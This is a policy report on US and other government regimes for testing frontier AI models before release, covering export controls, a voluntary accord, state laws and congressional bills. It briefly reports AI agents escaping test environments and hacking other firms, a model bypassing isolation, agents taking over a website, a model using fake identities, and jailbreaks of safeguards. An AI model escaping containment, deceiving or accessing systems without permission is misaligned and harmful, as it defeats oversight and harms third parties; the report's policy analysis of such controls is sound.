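On 26 June, Commerce eased the controls with a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again but did not address Fable. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who based the decision on his department's assessment of the risk that the models would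 fall into the wrong hands.

By then an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. An order that lasts only 18 days is hard to challenge because the government can withdraw it before a court rules. The legal question may therefore stay open until the government issues another such order.

### A limited launch and an unpublished framework

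OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model openly on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly.

Segerson and Miceli's model of voluntary agreements helps to explain why a company would accept such a request. A firm should accept a voluntary measure if it costs no more than the cost of compulsion multiplied by the probability of compulsion. If a day of limited release cost OpenAI as much as a day of shutdown, a 12-day delay would be worth accepting only if OpenAI saw at least a two-thirds chance of an 18-day shutdown. But a day of delay was probably much cheaper than a day of shutdown, because OpenAI could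 keep selling its older models, whereas Anthropic had lost products that customers already relied on. OpenAI also could not know on 26 June that Anthropic's shutdown would end within days. Even a modest chance of similar treatment could have been enough to justify accepting the delay.

The administration had finished the order's voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and discussed it with leading AI companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

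*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the framework's terms: a 30-day review in secure environments, records of who uses a model, and limits on what government staff may do with it. These terms should reassure developers who worry about theft. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, even though anyone can download them and no later order can undo their release. By contrast, Commerce could make Anthropic withdraw Mythos.

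The government is also a large customer. In February the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress links this to a dispute over the company's contract for classified systems, and says that OpenAI signed its own a day after the government acted against Anthropic. In a memorandum on 5 June, the president directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Executive Order 14409 does not make early access a condition of any contract, but a company that hopes to sell to the NSA or the Pentagon has an obvious reason to agree to it.

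### Is this licensing?

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it, all without a statute. The article also warns that officials could secretly choose one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other, or hold back a model while a favoured competitor released its own. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

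The administration describes the scheme as voluntary and cites the order's express denial of any licensing power. The order also says the government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America ahead in AI. On this view, the export letter was a separate response to a specific danger, issued under a different law, and the department withdrew it once its assessment changed. OpenAI received a request and agreed to it.

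The administration is right about the legal form, but the arrangement could still be de facto licensing, which by definition involves no legal requirement. The useful test is whether a developer could have refused. Altman's message suggests that OpenAI did not think refusing was a good idea, and the company waited for permission before its wider launch. No company is known to have refused such a request, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. The export letter is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Commerce sent it after Anthropic had released its models and cited a reported jailbreak, not a refusal to cooperate, as the reason.

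Conner's term fits the launch of GPT-5.6 well. Whether it fits later launches depends on a framework that only the government and selected companies have read. Publishing the unclassified parts would help the administration's case, because outsiders could check whether the terms allow a developer to refuse.

### The September accord

By September the administration faced a different worry, as OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump, tech executives release 'morally binding' accord* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

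WebIndia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor the abilities and behaviour of its models during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls; and
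- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the teams and auditors.

None of these gives the government access to a model. The company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board, so the accord is a scheme for private auditing. It could complement government testing, because an auditor can examine a company's practices year-round, whereas testing under the order takes place shortly before a model's release. But it should not count as an extension of pre-deployment access.

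Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, and that the accord contained no penalties or timetable.

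One of the companies wrote the text, so it was unlikely to require much that they were not already doing. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. EPA's 33/50 programme similarly gave companies credit for cuts they had made before it began. Existing practices had also failed at least once. OpenAI disclosed in August that a model involved in a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet.

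The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it names no event or date that would trigger this. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that people close to the accord already disagreed about its purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". If Amodei is right, the accord is a draft for binding rules, but if the administration shares Sacks's view, companies have less reason to expect a law, which weakens the threat that makes voluntary schemes work.

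A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks, and one of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks.

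On 3 December the task force and the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on a schedule. By the end of the month each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026).

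These dates improve on the September text, but they require companies to hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors will check. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different ones, and a company with low standards could pass its audit more easily than one with high standards. The accord does commit the companies to meet regularly and develop shared standards, and auditors could reasonably insist on seeing those before they give an opinion.

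### What testers receive

The arrangements differ in who does the testing, when it happens and what it covers.

| Arrangement | Who tests | When | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (by 2024) | CAISI, under its earlier name | Before and after release | Cyber, biological and chemical |
| Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | CAISI | Before and after release | Cyber, biological and chemical |
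| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Federal agencies, with the NSA setting the threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Cyber |
| White House accord (September 2026) | An auditor the company hires | Not tied to a release | Controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on unintended access to other systems |

The order's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. How long testers need also depends on what else they receive, such as computing power, technical help and the company's own results.

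A thorough test also requires two versions of a model, one with its safeguards and one without. If a finished model refuses almost every request to write attack code, a tester with only that version can learn how well the refusals hold up but may badly underestimate what the model could do without them. Testing the version without safeguards shows the model's full ability, but not how hard it is to get past the safeguards. The June dispute concerned both questions, because officials feared that a jailbreak would unlock abilities that the safeguards normally blocked. The order does not guarantee access to either version. It refers only to "access to covered frontier models" and leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

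The order lets a developer consult the government about a model under development, but the 30-day access period never begins if the company doesn't plan to release the model. A model used only inside the company can still do harm if it escapes the systems meant to contain it, as the Hugging Face breach suggests. The accord is broader than the order on this point because its controls apply during training as well as after release. A drafter who wants government testers to see internal models should tie access to a level of ability or to first use inside the company.

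There is little public evidence about what the tests have achieved. Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed problems that CAISI and Britain's AISI had found. This is still the best argument for pre-deployment access, and it holds even if the testers have no power to block a model. But because the early agreements did not provide for public reports, outsiders cannot count the problems, judge how serious they were or tell how many of them went unfixed at each company. The testers could publish those totals once a year without revealing how any attack worked.

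Officials learned through another company of the jailbreak that led to the June letter, after the models had gone on sale. Testing before release cannot find everything, especially when a few officials have weeks to look for what millions of users could find over months. Agreements that continue after release, as CAISI's do, are therefore more useful than a single inspection beforehand.

### Britain's access by agreement

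AISI also depends on developers' consent because it has no legal right to demand access to a model. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said it would seek legislation to regulate developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

Most of the leading developers are American, so British access also depends on decisions in Washington. As written, the June letter covered all foreign persons, including British officials, who would have needed an American export licence to use Mythos or Fable. One of Conner's unanswered questions is whether the August framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British law could require an American company to provide access that the US government discourages. Ministers who want a reliable right to test would need an understanding with the United States as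 well as an act of Parliament.

### Applying the measures from chemical testing

The audit of EPA's chemical testing programme measured participation, delivery, quality, the treatment of non-participants and verification. Participation in the AI schemes looks weaker when their membership lists are compared. CAISI has announced testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The accord has six signatories, but only four companies appear on both lists. Microsoft agreed to government testing but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not in either round of testing agreements. Amazon, which made the 2023 pledges, is on neither list. A government that wants a meaningful participation rate should first publish a list of frontier developers and then report which have joined each scheme.

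Delivery will soon be easier to measure, because six companies have five commitments each, making 30 items due by the end of January 2027. Outsiders should be able to confirm that a company has announced a timetable and, if it names the firm, that it has hired an auditor. Confirming that an internal team is actually functioning will be much harder. The equivalent measure for government testing would be the share of major releases that testers examined beforehand, but nobody publishes it.

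There is even less basis for judging quality. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the 2023 pledges, along with uneven detail in what companies had published, as a core source of disagreement between their scorers. The accord is also ambiguous, because it does not define an adequate control or specify how much an auditor must be allowed to see. The auditors have no date for finishing, as Stan notes, so a company could meet every published deadline and still have no completed audit.

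Non-participants Microsoft and Amazon have faced no public penalty, and the order provides none for a developer that declines to share a model. The Congressional Research Service therefore warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. The only company that lost its models, Anthropic, had agreed to government testing in 2024, before most of its competitors. Companies that stayed out of EPA's programme had little to fear, but an AI company might conclude that joining offers no protection, which would discourage participation even more.

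Verification currently depends on auditors whom the companies choose and pay, and on what the companies tell the government. The task force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", which is understandable after the summer's hacks. But reports will go to the same administration that took two models off the market within days of learning about a jailbreak, so a company that finds a similar flaw may reasonably hesitate to report it. Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by sending reports to a body that could not punish anyone, or by promising not to use a prompt report against the person who made it. Michael's reporting system could offer companies a similar promise, with exceptions for recklessness and for dangers that need immediate action.

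## Laws and bills on compulsory AI testing

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, but none requires a company to give the government access to a model before release. The EU's AI Act does not routinely require it either, although the European Commission can now examine a particular model. In the United States, access before release is still voluntary. Several proposals before Congress would make it mandatory, and one would place government testers inside the companies.

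### What the enacted laws require

At the 2024 Seoul summit, developers promised to write frameworks for managing serious risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, made that promise a legal duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine schemes, including six state bills, the EU code and the Seoul pledges. Under all nine, a developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least a redacted version, assesses its models' risks and takes steps to reduce them.

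State bills that stayed close to what companies already did became law, while the most demanding ones failed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"). The later laws in California, New York and Illinois have no such requirement. Legislators also added compulsory outside evaluation to drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, then removed it from the final texts. Both laws make publishing and reporting compulsory but leave outside testing voluntary, requiring a company only to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

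Singer and colleagues defend this approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws. California lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, which officials can then check. Singer and colleagues also think the state needs stronger outside evaluation and must make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

The duty to report incidents may have a serious gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls. If a model broke out of a test and entered another company's computers without damaging anything, its developer might not have to report the incident.

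Illinois added independent verification in SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, a large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and give the report to the state. It must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, it must send officials a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The federal executive order's access period does not cover these models if the company has no plan to release them.

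The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, including its own framework, rather than whether its models are safe. A company could fully comply with an undemanding framework. The audit is annual, so it may come months before or after a model's release.

CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more kinds of risk and a wider range of harms than any American state law. The AI Act does not require outside evaluation. But The Next Web reported in August 2026 that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

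The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to an October report in The Next Web. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model until its developer is ready to sell it.

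### What Congress is considering

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that it appeared days after the president's order on voluntary reviews. The draft would have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, a basis in statute, but American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the standards CAISI would write as voluntary.

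Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

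On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That day opponents also blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill, which would have required access 45 days before release, and six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord. The timing may be a coincidence, but the accord gave opponents of a law a voluntary alternative to cite.

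Three stronger proposals followed. Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act the same day and have since released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They consider SAFE the strongest.

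| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Main duty | Access before release | Blocking and penalties | Timing and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for high-revenue firms | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | None required | No shutdown provision; state attorney general enforces | Signed September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | None required | No shutdown provision; state attorney general enforces | Signed December 2025 |
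| Illinois SB 315 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million annual revenue | Framework, incident reports and yearly independent audit | None for government; auditors are not tied to releases | No shutdown provision; reports go to the attorney general | Takes effect 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, including smaller ones the EU designates | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Commission can evaluate a model, but not as a routine step | Commission can restrict market access and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Commission's powers began 2 August 2026 |
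| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; tiers by revenue and AI spending | Framework and yearly audit | Licensed private bodies assess the largest developers | Commerce Department can suspend a model | Framework and audit due a year after enactment; thresholds reviewed every two years |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Obtain approval before release | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
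| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Meet government safety standards | Government testers inside the company, before internal use or release | Commerce secretary can block release; civil penalties | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | The most advanced models | Duty of care | Disputed | Government can block; company can go to court | Stalled by 29 September 2026 |
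| Anthropic's leaked draft | Frontier developers | Outside evaluation | Evaluators who certify themselves | Only a federal court can block | No power to set standards later |

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these that have not passed by early January 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of its duties would not begin until September 2028, eight months after SB 315 takes effect in Illinois. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

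### Who can stop a model

The proposals differ most on what happens if officials think a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. The senators' terms would let the government block the model and defend its decision in court afterwards. A draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the Commerce Department to win in court before blocking it.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the procedure in the draft, which leaked in October. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a campaign group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

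Anthropic has good reason to want a court involved, because the government withdrew June's export controls on the company's models before any court could rule on them. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

The procedure determines who is harmed by delay. If a court takes 30 days to decide, Anthropic's draft leaves a dangerous model on sale for that time, and nobody can recover the weights if the developer has published them. Under the senators' terms, the developer of a safe model loses 30 days of sales, which is costly but easier to repair.

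Congress could let officials issue an emergency order that expires after, say, 14 days unless a judge extends it. It could also require them to publish their reasons, leaving out any details that would help attackers. TSA's emergency directives for pipelines worked in a similar way, except that a board of senior officials reviewed them. A judge would be more independent but would need technical advice at short notice.

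### Thresholds for one invented developer

American laws mostly select developers by size. Illinois defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, combines this threshold with two tiers of developer, based on revenue and AI spending in the previous three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

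A large developer would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed private body to assess whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage.

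Larkfield, an invented developer, has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and spent $4 billion on AI development in three years. Its revenue was $200 million last year and $350 million over those three years.

Under SB 315, Larkfield is a frontier developer but not a large one, because its annual revenue is below $500 million. It must publish basic information about each new model and report critical incidents, but it does not need a framework or a yearly audit. Under the July FRONTIER text, it is a large developer and needs both. It does not need the licensed assessment, because neither its revenue nor its spending reaches the top tier. The EU's computing threshold is lower than the American one, so Larkfield's model would also come under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

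If Larkfield's annual revenue reached $600 million in 2028, the Illinois audit duty would apply 90 days later, even though its model might be no more dangerous than the year before. The FRONTIER text deals with this better by also counting what a developer spends, since AI companies may spend billions before they earn much. But its main duties apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would therefore be exempt from those duties, even if it used a very capable model internally.

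The FRONTIER text also makes the thresholds harder to avoid. It adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, so Larkfield could not get below the thresholds by splitting in two. It counts the computing used to train an existing model further, so a developer could not stay below the computing threshold by training in stages.

Computing thresholds go out of date because ordinary developers cross them as computing gets cheaper, and because a dangerous model may fall below them as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and would no longer count as a frontier model in Illinois.

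The July FRONTIER text deals only with the first problem. The regulator would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The same section requires the thresholds to cover every developer whose work presents catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient training. In some years the regulator could meet that requirement only by lowering a threshold, which it could not do. The restriction protects small firms from an agency that wants to expand its reach, but it leaves Congress to correct thresholds that are too high, which is the more dangerous error. The EU's power to designate smaller models is a better answer, if officials notice those models in time.

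A threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely, but the executive order's version relies on a classified test that developers cannot run themselves. SB 315 and the FRONTIER text use capability at a later stage. A developer large enough to be covered must set its own risk thresholds in its framework and explain how it will respond if a model reaches them. It could choose thresholds that its models are unlikely to reach for years, and an audit of compliance with the framework would not catch this. That is a strong reason to extend the adequacy assessment beyond very large developers.

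### What prompted the bills

The bill most clearly linked to specific events is one from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would bring back the kill switch. Lieu's office cites two incidents as reasons for it: an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down Anthropic's models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

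*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) lists later incidents. Britain's AISI reported that an Anthropic model had used several fake identities, and in May OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board. The public learned of the website takeover in September, weeks after OpenAI officials had. This delay supports compulsory incident reporting more than access before release, because the agents had acted before anyone outside knew about them.

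In July, more than 1,300 people working at leading AI companies, including some chief executives, added to the pressure by asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill that would require CAISI to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to this appeal. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers, and called for safety standards set by the government and audits that companies could not refuse.

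Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, one of whom blamed the company's dislike of their concern for safety. The frontier AI laws in California and Illinois protect whistleblowers, but CSIS found no such protection in New York's RAISE Act.

The June draft of a federal law came before the incidents, but the incidents may have changed what legislators were willing to propose. The June draft would have overridden state laws, while the texts of late 2026 leave stronger state laws in place and give the government more power over models. An election also took place between those texts. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, so the change may partly reflect that they now expect to write the law.

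The campaign had already turned against the industry's allies. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposed AI regulation and started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations for the quarter before the election. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that funds supporting AI safety had become a major force by then. Republicans were also under pressure. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House energy and commerce committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

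President Trump's opposition is the main reason to doubt that a law will follow soon. In September the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed their call as a conspiracy against AI, although a poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. A company deciding how much to do voluntarily may therefore think a federal law unlikely while he is president.

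State law is a more immediate threat. On 18 November California published a report commissioned by its governor. It called for emergency shutdown orders, independent monitors in AI companies and a power to cap AI that develops its own successors. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised that from January he would work with the legislature on the recommendations. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that states are the best hope for fast action.

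A California testing law can also protect people in other states without those states copying it, because a developer normally offers the same model across the country. If California made a developer fix a flaw before release, users in Texas would benefit too. California's data breach notice law protected only its own residents, so other states had to copy it to protect theirs.

### The dispute over preemption

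The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace the frontier laws of all three states. State attorneys general could still have sought penalties, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own. The July bill narrowed the preemption to auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models.

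The best argument for preemption is that one model serves the whole country. If California ordered a model shut down, it would be deciding for users in every other state, most of whom had no vote. The order might also cut off federal agencies that wanted to keep using the model. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, makes the related case for one national standard instead of fifty separate state ones.

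Only three states currently have frontier AI laws, and these impose largely the same duties. A company that prepares for the Illinois audit will have done much of the work that California and New York require. The burden on companies would grow if Michigan and Massachusetts passed the bills they are considering, particularly if each state defined an incident differently.

Not all opponents object to a federal law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but argues that its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Anthropic's draft did badly by this criterion because it would have displaced the three state laws without allowing the Commerce Department to set standards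 later. Anthropic has since admitted that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

The three latest federal texts do not override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". A federal minimum suits duties such as audits, because a company can meet the strictest version everywhere. It suits emergency shutdowns less well, because one state's order can take a model away from everyone. Congress could let states require more testing and disclosure but have a single federal court hear requests for a national shutdown, including those brought by states. If Congress does preempt state testing laws, it should set an expiry date for the preemption, as the June draft did, so that companies have a reason to support improvements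 to the federal law.

### Who would do the testing

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass a test before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with testing every model. EPA's long backlog under the chemicals law supports this warning.

However, there are far fewer frontier developers than chemical makers. The institute counts about five and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. Suppose five companies each release six major models a year, and a team of ten needs three weeks to test each one. That is 90 weeks of work, which two teams could do in a year. If the law also covered significant updates and each company made 20 releases a year, testing would take 300 weeks and need about seven teams. The definition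 of an update therefore affects the budget as much as the number of companies does, and the July FRONTIER text leaves that definition to the regulator.

The best argument for private testers is that they can adapt faster than a government agency. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes this model, made this argument when endorsing the FRONTIER Act in a press release carried by Capitol Releases. He said that fixed rules would not work and that competing verifiers should answer for real-world results. Private firms may also find it easier to pay the salaries that AI specialists can earn.

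Competition can also lower standards. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, who supported much of the June draft, pointed out that evaluators who certify themselves, as Anthropic's draft allowed, would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. To prevent this, the FRONTIER text would require evaluators to hold a licence, which they would lose if a model they had approved failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless they had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives evaluators a reason to report problems. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless evaluator could go undetected for years, and the regulator would need to repeat some of the tests itself.

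For a handful of developers, government testing before release seems the better choice, with private auditors checking company practices during the year. Government testing needs reliable funding. Cooley notes that New York and Illinois charge large developers to help pay for administering their laws, and Congress could do the same to fund CAISI. The charge should be annual, because a fee for each release would bring in less money when companies kept their most capable models for internal use.

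### What the public should see

Companies and security officials have a strong case for keeping some results secret. A report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and details of training could help competitors. Disclosure can also make auditors less frank. Cooley warns that an audit could give regulators a "roadmap" to a company's weaknesses and become evidence in a lawsuit, and it advises developers to review the role of legal privilege before their first audit. A company that follows this advice may withhold some of its most candid discussions from the auditor.

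The case for publication is that secrecy has already kept the public from learning things it needed to know. OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' takeover of the German website, and outsiders still cannot read the federal framework for voluntary testing.

SB 315 is a reasonable compromise because officials receive the audit report while the public sees a summary and a redacted copy. Its weak point is who chooses the redactions. The July FRONTIER text provides for rules on how companies must justify what they remove, and a regulator could also check a sample of redactions itself. The public should always be told that a test took place, which version of the model the testers had, how long they had it, and how many serious problems remained unfixed at release.
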